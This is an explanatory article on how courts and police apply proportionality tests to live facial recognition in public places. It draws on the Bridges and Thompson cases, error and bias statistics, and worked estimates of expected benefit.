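# Proportionality tests for biometric surveillance in public places

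## Live facial recognition and the legal test of proportionality

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of faces, in near real time. Police forces use it in streets and at large events to find suspects, escaped prisoners and missing people, and some shops and nightclubs use it to identify people they have barred. To find one such person, the software must measure the face of everyone who walks by. A proportionality test is the legal method for deciding whether the benefits of an action justify its effects on people's rights. Its four steps are legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balancing. Courts in Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union use some version of it, and British judges have applied it to facial recognition since 2019.

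### How a deployment runs

A deployment is one use of the system at a given place, for a given time, with a given watchlist, the set of face images the system searches for. A listed person is anyone whose image is on the watchlist, and a passer-by is anyone else the cameras scan. The Court of Appeal described the process in detail in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), which Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought against his local force.

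The police start by compiling the watchlist, mostly from photographs they have taken of people in custody. Software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that records measurements of the face. A camera at the site films people as they pass. The software finds each face in the footage, makes a template of it and compares that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a higher score means the two images are more likely to show the same person. When a score passes a set value, the match threshold, the system raises an alert.

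Lowering the match threshold produces more false alerts, which point to the wrong person, while raising it lets more people on the watchlist pass undetected. The manufacturer generally suggests a value, which users of most systems can change. The match threshold is separate from the deployment threshold, which is the level of harm, suspicion or danger that must exist before the police may deploy the cameras.

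After an alert, an officer compares the two images. If the officer thinks they show different people, nothing more happens. Otherwise, colleagues nearby may approach the person, ask questions and, where the law allows, search or arrest them. The check does not catch every mistake. In February 2024, officers in London stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after an alert matched him to his brother, and made him prove his identity although they doubted the match, according to the High Court's judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026).

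In South Wales, the live facial recognition system deleted every biometric template immediately, whether or not it matched, along with face images that matched nobody. It kept images that triggered an alert for at most 24 hours, and the force kept a report on each match for 31 days. The ordinary video from the cameras also stayed on file for 31 days, the usual period for CCTV.

In one of the deployments that Bridges challenged, on 21 December 2017, the force parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, from 8 am to 4 pm. The watchlists held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The system raised ten alerts, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. The judges thought that the force might have scanned around 500,000 faces over some fifty deployments in 2017 and 2018, or roughly 10,000 per deployment.

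Ten police forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by the time the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). Police also use facial recognition after the event, comparing a picture from a crime scene with custody photographs, and they run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the national police database. Proportionality is a more pressing question for live deployments because they scan everyone in the street, while the later searches start with a person the police already have a reason to identify.

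Machines can also recognise people by voice, iris or the way they walk, and the EU's AI Act uses a wider term, remote biometric identification, for identifying people at a distance by any bodily feature. Using a station microphone to search for one voice among thousands would raise the same question as the van in Cardiff. But almost all the practice and case law concern faces.

### The four steps

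Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life but lets the state interfere for purposes such as preventing crime, provided the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges interpret this phrase as requiring proportionality. Proportionality entered European law from German administrative law, but the four-step test British courts use draws most heavily on Canadian law, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains.

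The Canadian source of the proportionality test is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). A man charged with possessing drugs in order to sell them challenged a law that presumed this intention from possession alone. The judges accepted that curbing the drug trade was important enough to limit a right, but struck the law down because possessing a small amount does not suggest an intention to sell. In the British case, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court quashed a Treasury order requiring every financial institution to stop dealing with an Iranian bank. Lord Sumption, for the majority, and Lord Reed, who dissented, each worded the test's four questions slightly differently, and later courts quote both.

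| Step | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | The aim is "pressing and substantial" | The aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right |
| Suitability | A "rational connection" links the limit to the aim | A rational connection links the measure to the aim |
| Necessity | "Minimal impairment": the limit goes no further than it reasonably must | No less intrusive measure would do without unacceptably compromising the aim |
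| Balancing | "Final balancing": the good effects outweigh the bad | The measure strikes a fair balance between individual rights and the interests of the community |

The EU's Court of Justice applies much the same test, requiring a measure to be appropriate and necessary, to be the least onerous available, and not to cause disadvantages disproportionate to its aims.

A hypothetical deployment shows what each step involves. Police are looking for a man suspected of a stabbing. They have a good photograph of him but no address, and two witnesses have seen him on a particular shopping street. They plan to park a facial recognition van there from noon to six on a Saturday, with only his face on the watchlist, and expect about 20,000 people to walk past.

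The aim is easy to accept because arresting a violent suspect clearly matters, but it must be stated precisely. If the police add several hundred other names to the watchlist, the stabbing no longer explains the whole deployment, and the other names need an aim of their own. Canadian courts are similarly wary of aims stated in broad or idealised terms, because every later step of the test refers back to the aim and almost any measure would serve "public safety".

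To pass the suitability test, a government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may further the goal, according to *Section 1*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the clause of the Canadian Charter that governs limits on rights. Two sightings of the man in the street would surely be enough. The plan would fail the test if the police knew that he had left the country, or if their only photograph of him was too blurred to yield a usable template.

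At the necessity step, a court asks whether a less intrusive measure would serve the aim about as well. Suppose police use a live facial recognition van to look for a man on a shopping street. They could instead have two officers watch the street with a copy of his photograph, go through the shops' existing CCTV, or run the van for two hours rather than six. Two officers scanning a Saturday crowd by eye would probably miss him, so the van may pass this step. It would fail if the police had known where he was sleeping, because they could have looked for him there.

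Even if the plan passes all of these tests, the court must still weigh what the van may achieve against what it does to the people in the street. In Lord Reed's formulation, the importance of the aim counts only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". A stabbing is very serious, but the court must consider how much the van would contribute to catching the man, and that contribution may be small if he rarely visits the street.

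Officers assess proportionality before deploying live facial recognition, and judges assess it again if someone sues. In the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions against Russia, the majority held that a court must decide for itself whether a measure is proportionate, not just whether the official acted rationally. The court should still give weight to an official's view where the official has better information or answers to the public for the decision. The majority gave ministers wide latitude on foreign policy, but its reasoning does not suggest that a police inspector choosing where to use facial recognition would get as much.

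### Necessity and legality

Lawyers easily confuse balancing with necessity, partly because the Convention uses the word "necessary". Many English lawyers took a formula from a 1998 judgment by Lord Clyde for the whole test, but it stopped at necessity and left out balancing. In *Samaroo and Sezek v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2001) the Court of Appeal kept the two apart. Judges first ask whether less intrusive means could achieve the aim. If not, they ask whether the effect on the people concerned is still excessive. By 2011 the Supreme Court had made balancing a separate fourth question.

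Changing the facts of the invented case shows how necessity differs from balancing. If the man in the shopping street is wanted for stealing a bicycle, has no address and avoids the police, the van may be the only way to find him. Using it is then necessary, but scanning 20,000 people to find a bicycle thief looks excessive, and a court could only say so at the balancing step. If instead he has stabbed someone and the police know his address, the van is unnecessary despite the gravity of the crime, because they can go to his home.

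Courts also apply the necessity test with some restraint. Lord Reed borrowed a remark from the American judge Harry Blackmun, that a judge with any imagination can nearly always think of something a little less drastic. Canadian courts likewise accept a measure that falls within a range of reasonable alternatives. Much also depends on how the police define their aim. If they aim to find a particular man on a particular Saturday, few milder methods would work, but several might if they aim to find him within a month. A force that defines its aim narrowly enough will usually pass the necessity test, and the case then depends on whether the measure strikes a fair balance.

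Legality concerns the rules behind a deployment. Article 8 requires any interference to be "in accordance with the law", which means that the rules must be public, let people foresee how the police will use their powers, and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Judges consider legality before proportionality. If the rules fail, the interference is unlawful and judges need not consider whether it is proportionate.

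Bridges won on legality but lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal found the rules in South Wales too loose on where the cameras could go and who could go on a watchlist, since one category covered people "where intelligence is required". That made the use of the system unlawful. Because counsel had argued proportionality in full, the judges also ruled on it, and they found that the use of the van in Queen Street was proportionate even though it lacked a proper legal basis. Conversely, a statute could clearly allow police to scan any street at any hour for people with unpaid parking fines, but its clarity would not make the scanning proportionate.

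The claimants in the 2026 High Court case challenged London's policy only on legality, not on proportionality. Clarity is an issue for the government too. The Home Office says a resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and detailed local policy to understand the basis for cameras on the high street. Ministers intend to codify the rules in a police reform bill, and in July 2026 they were still working out its details, according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

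### Two sides and no common unit

The parties in Bridges's case agreed on most of the proportionality test. Neither side disputed the aim or the suitability of the cameras, and on appeal his lawyers made no submissions on necessity. They disagreed about the fair balance. The lower court had found the balance fair because the police had acted openly, for a limited time and over a small area, in search of particular people. One deployment led to two arrests, and the other identified a person who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. Nobody was wrongly arrested, and the computer had processed and discarded Bridges's own data almost instantly.

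Each of these points is relevant, but the list doesn't show how much weight each one carries. It is therefore unclear whether the balance would have held with one arrest or none, or if the van had stayed for a month. Bridges's lawyers argued that the court should have counted the effect on everyone the cameras scanned. The Court of Appeal replied that the effect on each person was negligible, that simply multiplying it by the number of people could not give it more weight, and that the balancing exercise "is not a mathematical one" and calls for judgement.

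The judges are reluctant because the two sides of the balance are what the UK Supreme Court calls "incommensurate values", meaning that no single scale measures both. Judges can therefore reach different results using the same test. In *Bank Mellat*, the whole court approved Lord Reed's statement of the principles but, according to the UK Human Rights Blog, the majority and minority applied them in wildly different ways.

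Canadian case law offers little guidance on how heavy a loss must be before it outweighs a gain. The Department of Justice Canada counts a single Supreme Court case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which a measure passed every other step and failed at final balancing. Perhaps bad laws tend to fail earlier, at the necessity step, where a judge can point to a concrete alternative. Judges may also hesitate to strike down a law based on a comparison they cannot measure.

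For the van in the shopping street, a judge who follows the Court of Appeal has to weigh the privacy loss to some 20,000 people, whose faces the software briefly processes and then deletes, against the risk of another stabbing if the man stays at large. Legal theorists have proposed formulas for comparing such harms, but the judge has no common unit in which to state them.

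## Privacy loss: what a deployment costs the people scanned

Privacy loss is the intrusion a deployment causes, and it is greater for some people than for others. Since September 2024, officers of the Metropolitan Police, London's largest force, have had to assume that a deployment affects people's right to private life when they walk past the cameras, when the police put them on a watchlist, and when an officer approaches them after an alert. The High Court set out the policy at length in 2026.

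Passers-by usually lose the least, because the software deletes their templates at once and no officer learns who they were, but the law still treats the scan as an interference with private life. In 2019, the judges who first heard Edward Bridges's case held that police interfere when software extracts biometric data from someone's picture, even if the data lasts only a moment, because the data is unique to that person. They held that merely photographing someone in a public place is not an interference. The Court of Appeal later placed live facial recognition somewhere between two other police practices, storing photographs and notes on a database and keeping fingerprints and DNA.

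A listed person starts to lose privacy when the police decide to search for them, before they go near a camera. If the system finds them, the police learn where they are at that moment and may question or arrest them. A man wanted for rape has little reason to complain about that, but London's watchlists may also include missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime. An adult who has fled a violent relative may have good reasons for not wanting to be found, and the police may not know those reasons.

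A passer-by stopped on a false alert temporarily loses as much privacy as a suspect does. Officers may question them and demand proof of identity, and the system keeps their image longer than other people's.

### What raises or lowers the loss

In December 2025 the Home Office published the factors it intends to use to judge how far biometric technology interferes with privacy. It did not weight them. Most are easy to apply to a police van on a shopping street.

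| Home Office factor | The van on the shopping street |
|---|---|
| Whether people give their data voluntarily | Nobody volunteers, though people who notice the signs can turn back |
| Whether the use is overt or covert | A marked van intrudes less than a hidden camera |
| Whether the space is public or private, and of what kind | People expect less privacy on a high street than outside a clinic |
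| Whether the person is the subject of an investigation | Almost none of the people scanned are |
| Who has access to the data and the results | Officers see the alerts, and in London the software blurs all other faces |
| Whether the system locates people, identifies them or makes inferences about them | It locates listed people, and guessing at moods as well would intrude further |
| How many people a search affects, and to what degree | Thousands of people, each for a moment |
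| Whether the authorities collected the images for another purpose | A custody photograph raises fewer objections than a passport photograph |

The Home Office also lists the seriousness of the harm the police want to prevent. That seems to belong on the security side of the balance. The software measures a passer-by's face in the same way whether the police want a murderer or a shoplifter. If a more serious crime both reduces the privacy loss and increases the security harm, the test counts its seriousness twice. The public does care about the purpose. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 people, 89% accepted live facial recognition for murder and 56% for antisocial behaviour. But respondents probably weighed the intrusion against the crime, rather than judging the intrusion alone.

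The list omits how long a deployment lasts, how long the police keep the data, and the error rate. Duration mattered in Bridges's case, where the judges relied on the van's limited time and small footprint. Fixed cameras can stay in place for much longer. During a six-month pilot in Croydon with cameras on lampposts and similar structures, more than 470,000 people passed and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). A resident who shops there may have passed the cameras dozens of times. The High Court declined to consider what might follow from permanent cameras, calling it speculation.

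The Court of Appeal thought it "crucial" that unmatched data be deleted automatically and almost instantly. If the police kept the templates, they could later reconstruct where a passer-by had been, which is a different and much larger loss of privacy than a momentary comparison.

Under London's policy, officers should assume that people expect less privacy on a busy central street than in a quiet suburban park, but cameras on a busy street also scan more faces. At the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, the cameras scanned about 97 faces a minute on one day in November 2024. In Thornton Heath, a suburb in south London, they scanned fewer than nine a minute on a day that September. At those rates, they would scan about 35,000 people in six hours at Westfield and 3,200 in Thornton Heath. Whether Westfield was the more intrusive deployment depends on whether the number of people scanned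 matters.

The purpose of a deployment also matters. In *Your face is not new to me*, Mobilio (2023) ranks police uses by the concern they raise. Catching a fugitive raises the least, investigating a person's movements raises more, and preventing a future crime raises the most, partly because the person watched has not yet committed the offence.

### Whether many small intrusions add up

The Court of Appeal gave two replies, in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), to the argument that it should count the intrusion on everyone near the cameras. The narrower one concerned how Bridges had framed his claim, which was that the police had used the cameras against him on two particular days. Had he challenged a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, the judges thought it might well be right to weigh the effect on every person affected. Their broader reply would cover any deployment,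 and its reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Measuring a passer-by's face and deleting the result at once has a negligible effect on that person.
2. The effect on each other passer-by is just as negligible.
3. An effect of very little weight does not become weightier because other people are affected too.
4. Scanning a crowd does no harm beyond its effects on the individuals in it.
5. So the privacy loss is negligible however many people the cameras scan.

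The judges stated the first three steps. They did not state the fourth, but the conclusion needs it.

The claim about weight is true in the sense that my loss does not grow because the cameras also scan you. But it does not follow that our combined loss is no greater than mine alone, which the conclusion requires. A thief who takes a penny from each of a million people has taken £10,000, even though no victim is poorer because the others were robbed too.

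The argument for counting people starts from the same facts:

1. Each scan interferes with a right, so there is some reason, however slight, to avoid it.
2. The reason to avoid scanning one person is equally strong however many others the cameras scan.
3. Reasons that concern different people accumulate.
4. So the more people a deployment scans, the greater the privacy loss.

London's policy adopts this conclusion by requiring an authorising officer to treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. An academic model that plots privacy loss and security harm on two axes also takes the number of people into account. Neither the argument nor the London policy specifies how fast privacy loss grows as more people are affected, and that rate matters a good deal.

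Suppose the police are looking for one man and could scan either 100 people on a housing estate or 100,000 people at a railway station, with the same chance of finding him. If the Court of Appeal is right, the two deployments cause the same privacy loss, so the police have no privacy reason to choose the estate. At the necessity step, scanning a street for two hours would likewise count as no less intrusive than scanning it for six. I doubt many people would accept this, because if the police can find the man by measuring 100 faces, they need some justification for measuring another 99,900.

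Simple addition gives too much weight to large numbers of small losses. It makes the station deployment a thousand times worse than the one on the estate, and enough scans would outweigh any crime, including murder. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon criticised this kind of sum in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. In his example, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television transmitter station, suffering painful shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon holds that they should free him at once, however many millions of viewers miss a few minutes of football. By the same reasoning, no number of momentary scans would outweigh a stabbing.

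Scanlon's example compares a grave harm with trivial ones, so it gives no reason to ignore numbers when the harm to be prevented is also modest. One could therefore hold that the intrusions of many scans can together outweigh a bicycle theft but never a killing. Scanning 100 people to find the thief might then be acceptable and scanning 100,000 excessive, while either deployment would be acceptable to find a killer. This middle position matches most people's reactions better than the other two. However, a van rarely offers a certain rescue like Jones's. It offers a small chance of preventing a crime against some unknown person, and anyone who refuses to add up small intrusions has to explain why small chances of safety should add up across the community.

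The Court of Appeal's method is open to the same complaint. It weighs the loss to one person against the interests of everybody else, so any measure will pass if each person's loss is small enough, however many people it affects. Bridges's lawyers pointed out that Lady Hale, in a 2015 Supreme Court case about student loans, had referred to the impact on the claimant "and others in her position". The judges replied that the answer could not depend on whether a judge had used the singular or the plural.

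Repeated scans of one person raise a different problem, because small effects on the same person can clearly add up, whatever one thinks about small effects on different people. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand imaginary torturers who each increase the pain of the same victims by an amount too small to notice, and who together leave them in agony. The Croydon resident who passes the cameras every week could have a serious complaint about the whole series of scans, even if the complaint about each day is negligible.

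The unstated assumption that a crowd loses nothing beyond what its members lose individually is also doubtful. After a van scans 100 people, residents can still cross the city without having their faces measured. If cameras cover every main station, everyone loses that freedom at once, including people who were at home that day.

The law does not rule out these arguments. The Metropolitan Police scanned 1,707,194 faces in 130 deployments in the eight months from September 2024. A claim against the whole programme would look much more like a challenge to a general measure. The 2026 case concerned a general policy, but only its legality, so the High Court did not need to decide whether to count everyone scanned.

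### Suspects and bystanders

Adding up scans treats every person's privacy loss alike, but it seems to matter whether someone has done anything to justify being watched. In a 2014 article, *Just Surveillance?*, the philosopher Kevin Macnish argued that the questions philosophers ask about war also apply to surveillance. On his view, those who watch others should ask whether the operation is proportionate, aim it at appropriate people, and limit its reach over everyone else.

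Jeff McMahan, who writes on the ethics of war, distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Narrow proportionality concerns harm to people who are liable to it, meaning that they have forfeited their right not to suffer it through their own conduct. Such harm is disproportionate if it exceeds what they are liable to. Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who are not liable. They keep all their rights, so only preventing a substantially greater harm can justify harming them.

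In their 2020 article *Out of Proportion?*, Kira Vrist Rønn and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen apply the distinction between narrow and wide proportionality to surveillance. Narrow proportionality covers the surveillance of liable people, and wide proportionality covers collateral intrusion, which affects other people as a side effect. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen call for an even stricter justification when the authorities intentionally intrude on someone who is not liable.

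A deployment can pass one test and fail the other. A shoplifter is plausibly liable to have the police locate and question them, so a van that finds one satisfies narrow proportionality. The 20,000 other people on the street are not liable to anything, and catching a shoplifter may not be important enough to justify measuring all their faces, as wide proportionality requires. A van searching for a man who has stabbed someone would probably pass both tests, but publishing a record of his movements would still exceed what he is liable to.

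It is harder to say whether the intrusion on passers-by is collateral. South Wales Police stated in its data protection assessment that it intended each deployment to "process as many individuals as possible". The software finds the suspect by measuring everyone, so the measuring is not accidental. But the police gain nothing from the passers-by themselves, and the scan would serve its purpose equally well if the suspect walked down an empty street. That makes the case milder than tapping an innocent woman's phone to hear her son, where the police need her conversations. If the scans count as intentional intrusion, Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen's stricter standard applies to nearly everyone in the street.

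The watchlist also includes people who are not liable. Missing people and victims have done nothing to lose their rights, so searching for them needs a different justification, such as their own safety. A suspect may also be innocent, and so not liable, even though the police have reasonable grounds to look for them.

### People who stay away

Cameras can also affect people who never pass them, if fear of the consequences leads them to give up a lawful activity. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. London officers have to consider whether cameras would deter people from a protest or a place of worship. They must also treat hospitals, clinics, legal advice centres, polling stations and schools as sensitive, because being there can reveal something about a person. These rules rest on reasonable predictions about behaviour, but they don't establish how many people the cameras would deter.

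The 2026 case includes direct evidence from Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. She was active in a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's Coronation, but decided not to attend after the police announced that they would use live facial recognition there. She avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. Her account shows that the cameras have kept someone away from a lawful protest, but she is a leading campaigner against the technology, so her choices are a poor guide to how the average demonstrator would behave.

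Covering one's face may not be an easy way to avoid being scanned. In a later statement, which the judges refused to admit as evidence, Carlo said she had seen police stop people for covering their faces near the cameras and that one officer had called this "suspicious activity".

Surveys give larger numbers but measure attitudes. In the Home Office survey, 8% of people thought it never acceptable for the police to use live facial recognition against crime, and another 29% thought it only sometimes acceptable. Mobilio cites a survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in which 17% of people were willing to share their facial image with public authorities for identification. Someone can disapprove of cameras and still go to a march, mosque or clinic. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare attendance at similar events with and without cameras, or ask people who stayed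 at home why.

Cameras could also reassure people that they can exercise their rights safely, and London officers may count this in a deployment's favour. A congregation that has received threats might welcome a camera van outside, though the cameras would still reveal its members' religion to the police.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Shaun Thompson, the community worker whom the system confused with his brother, is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols areas affected by youth violence and tries to keep young people out of trouble. The system flagged him as he walked past the cameras near London Bridge station. The brother was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson, so the police had stopped the alleged victim.

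When Thompson refused to give his fingerprints, the officers threatened to arrest him, even though they doubted they had the right man. He showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone, and they let him go after checking the police record on his brother. Thompson said the stop left him angry and distressed, and that he is scared the system will misidentify him again. The police later agreed to pay him a settlement.

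No reasonable court could call the loss from a stop like Thompson's negligible, even on its own. Whatever one thinks about momentary scans, the number of people scanned matters in one respect, because each additional face is another chance of such a stop.

### How often the system is wrong

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's software in 2023 on footage from real deployments. The software wrongly matched one face in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and one in 60,000 with 1,000 people on it. It compares each passing face with every face on the list, so a list ten times as long gives about ten times as many chances of a mistake. Adding names raises the risk of a wrong match for everyone who walks past. London's lists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025.

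The police have recorded fewer errors in the street. From January to 10 September 2024, London had one false alert for every 33,435 faces. From then until the end of the year, none of 453 alerts was false. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025, there were 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the same total of 12 for all of 2025. The cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces that year, according to the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Liang's (2026) *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that a trial by London's rail police produced one false match among more than 500,000 faces, and that the technology did not lead directly to any arrests.

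| Setting | Faces scanned per false alert | False alerts expected among 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, 10,000 people listed | 6,000 | 17 |
| Laboratory test, 1,000 people listed | 60,000 | 1.7 |
| London, January to 10 September 2024 | 33,435 | 3 |
| London, 2025 | about 290,000 | 0.3 |
| London rail trial | more than 500,000 | less than 0.2 |

At the 2024 false alert rate, deployments that scan 100 people each would produce about one false alert per 334 deployments, while a single deployment that scans 100,000 people would produce about three.

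The police raised the match threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, which probably explains part of the improvement. A live count may also miss some errors, since nobody can check whether an alert was correct if the person walks away before officers reach them.

These rates describe the risk to a passer-by. An officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which was 2.1%, or about one in 48, between January and September 2024. An alert was therefore good evidence but not proof, and under London's policy it does not by itself justify an arrest.

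### Who bears the errors

Ten people triggered false alerts in London between September 2024 and September 2025, and eight of them were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

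Whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on who walked past the cameras. If half the people scanned were Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten false alerts would fall on Black people about one time in 18. If a fifth were Black, this would happen about one time in 13,000. On this simple calculation, the force's explanation works only if Black people made up a large share of the crowd. That may have been true in some places, and Thompson complains that the police often send the cameras to areas with larger Black communities. Even an accurate system could burden Black Londoners more if it scans them more often.

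The composition of the watchlist could have a similar effect. Software tends to confuse people of the same ethnicity more than people of different ethnicities, so a Black passer-by is more likely to be wrongly matched when many of the listed people are Black.

The Metropolitan Police relies on the 2023 laboratory test, which found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. According to the OECD's incident record, *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns* (2025), an expert publicly rejected the claim that the study shows the system is free of bias. False matches are so rare that even a large test yields few of them, which makes a real difference between groups easy to miss.

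Bias can also affect people on the watchlist, by giving some a higher chance of being identified than others. University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to test live facial recognition during an Essex Police deployment, and the system correctly identified around half of those on the watchlist, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Computer Weekly reported that the results, published in March 2026, showed the system was more likely to identify men than women, and significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, concluded that a Black offender passing those cameras has a greater chance of being caught.

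Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) reports that the National Physical Laboratory also tested the Essex system and found a difference in the same direction, but did not consider it significant. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, disclosed that Essex had suspended its deployments after the Cambridge study, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force now believes that an updated algorithm has corrected the problem.

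## Security harm: what a deployment can be expected to prevent

The benefit of a deployment is the harm that would occur without it but not with it. Knife crime is a grave problem in London, but that does not show how much of it a facial recognition van on one street would prevent. The number of arrests does not measure the benefit either, because arresting a man who was about to attack someone prevents much more harm than arresting one who would have handed himself in the next morning.

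A deployment can prevent at most the security harm, which is the harm to expect if the police do not find the listed people. It usually prevents only part of that harm, because listed people may not walk past, the cameras may miss them, or officers might have found them anyway. According to the High Court, London's policy requires officers to consider how far a deployment will help achieve its objective and how well it would work compared with the alternatives. The policy sets no formula.

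### Four factors

For one listed person, the expected benefit is the product of four factors:

*harm prevented = seriousness × appearance probability × chance of capture × chance that the police would not soon have found the person anyway*

Seriousness is the harm the person would cause or suffer before being found, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A 5% chance of a stabbing counts as a twentieth of a stabbing. For a missing child, the harm is what the child might suffer.

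The appearance probability is the chance that the person passes the cameras during the deployment. It is high when the police have information about that person's movements, called "specific intelligence" in London's policy. More often the police choose a crime hotspot, an area a few hundred metres across where crime is high or rising fast, and know nothing about where any particular listed person will be that day. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Metropolitan Police's work on the technology, told the High Court that the force picks places likely to attract the people it is looking for, not places with large crowds.

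The chance of capture covers every step that must succeed once the person walks past, from the alert to officers reaching them before they disappear into a shop or station.

The hardest factor to estimate is whether the police would soon have found the person anyway, because nobody observes what would have happened. A yes-or-no answer is also too simple, because an arrest made two weeks earlier prevents two weeks' worth of harm. Prison prevents someone from harming the public only during the sentence.

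Multiplying the factors works only if each estimate takes the earlier ones as given. The Metropolitan Police normally announces deployments in advance on its website and social media, so a careful fugitive can stay away. The people who do walk past a marked van may be the careless ones, whom officers would have found quite easily by other means. If so, estimating each factor separately from averages for the whole watchlist will overstate the benefit.

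### A worked example

The numbers in this example about the stabbing suspect on the shopping street are invented. If he stays free for another month, there is a 5% chance that he will stab someone else. He has a 20% chance of walking past the van between noon and six, and if he does, there is a 70% chance that the system recognises him and officers stop him. Without the van, there is a 50% chance that he would still be free a month later.

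Multiplying these gives 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0035 stabbings prevented per deployment, on average. The police would have to run about 286 such deployments to prevent one stabbing, and at 20,000 people a time they would scan about 5.7 million faces.

Suppose instead that the police are looking for a man who has broken a court order to stay away from his former partner, who works in one of the shops. He is less likely to kill anyone but much more likely to turn up.

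| | Stabbing suspect | Man who broke the court order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm if he stays free for a month | 5%, a stabbing | 30%, an assault |
| Appearance probability | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of capture if he appears | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that he would otherwise stay free | 50% | 50% |
| Harm prevented per deployment | 0.0035 stabbings | 0.063 assaults |
| Deployments needed to prevent one such harm | 286 | 16 |

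A stabbing is worse than an assault, but it would have to be 18 times as bad for the search for the stabbing suspect to prevent as much harm.

The appearance probability can vary far more than the other factors. If nobody has seen the stabbing suspect and the police include him in the watchlist for a hotspot on the other side of London, his chance of passing the cameras might be one in 1,000. Although he is just as dangerous as before, the expected benefit of looking for him falls to 0.0000175 stabbings prevented, or one for every 57,000 deployments.

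Police can use a long watchlist to make up for the low chance that any one person on it will appear. If a list held 15,000 people as dangerous as this man, each with a one in 1,000 chance of walking past, a deployment would prevent about a quarter of a stabbing on average, which is 75 times the benefit of the targeted search. This is the best argument for hotspot deployments, and it is a good but limited one. Adding a name does not require scanning more people, although it raises the risk of false alerts.

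A real watchlist of 15,000 people mixes a few who are very dangerous with many whom the police want for lesser matters, and the total harm a deployment can be expected to prevent depends on that mixture. Having a murderer on the list does little to justify a deployment if the chance of finding him is one in 1,000.

### How many listed people the cameras find

Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, supplied the most useful figures on this in the 2026 High Court case. Its statistician, Arturo Lonighi, analysed the Metropolitan Police's 130 deployments in the eight months from September 2024, when the cameras scanned about 1.7 million people. The watchlists held between 13,419 and 19,199 names. On average, the police positively identified 0.06% of the people on the list, with rates ranging from zero to 0.16%.

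In an average deployment, police scanned about 13,100 faces against a list of 15,537 names and found about nine listed people, or roughly one for every 1,400 faces scanned. The chance that a given deployment would find a particular person on the list was therefore about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

These figures combine the appearance probability with part of the chance of capture, because the data don't distinguish people the system missed from people who never came. Software tests can help separate the two. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the National Physical Laboratory found the system used in Essex correctly identified 89% of listed people, compared with just over half in the Cambridge study. London uses different software, but if its identification rate was in that range, between 0.07% and 0.12% of the people on an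 average list walked past the cameras, or about 10 to 19 people per deployment.

The match threshold also affects the chance of capture. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised Essex Police not to set it above 55 on its system's scale, because the cameras might then miss offenders who threaten the public. Lowering it to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7%, but he thought this was not necessarily worth a 0.23% rise in the proportion of false alarms.

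Identifying someone on a watchlist does not always lead to an arrest. In 2025, 46% of live facial recognition alerts led to one, according to the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), which accompanied its consultation on new legislation. Very few of the other alerts were false. Some watchlists include people under court orders, such as a ban on approaching a victim, and the police can arrest them only if they have broken the order. At 46%, nine identifications would lead to about four arrests.

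Arrests per face scanned vary widely between forces and places.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | more than 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Essex, August 2024 until the pause | about 2.5 million | just over 120 | about 20,000 |
| Essex, after deployments resumed in April 2026 | more than 353,000 | 57 | about 6,200 |
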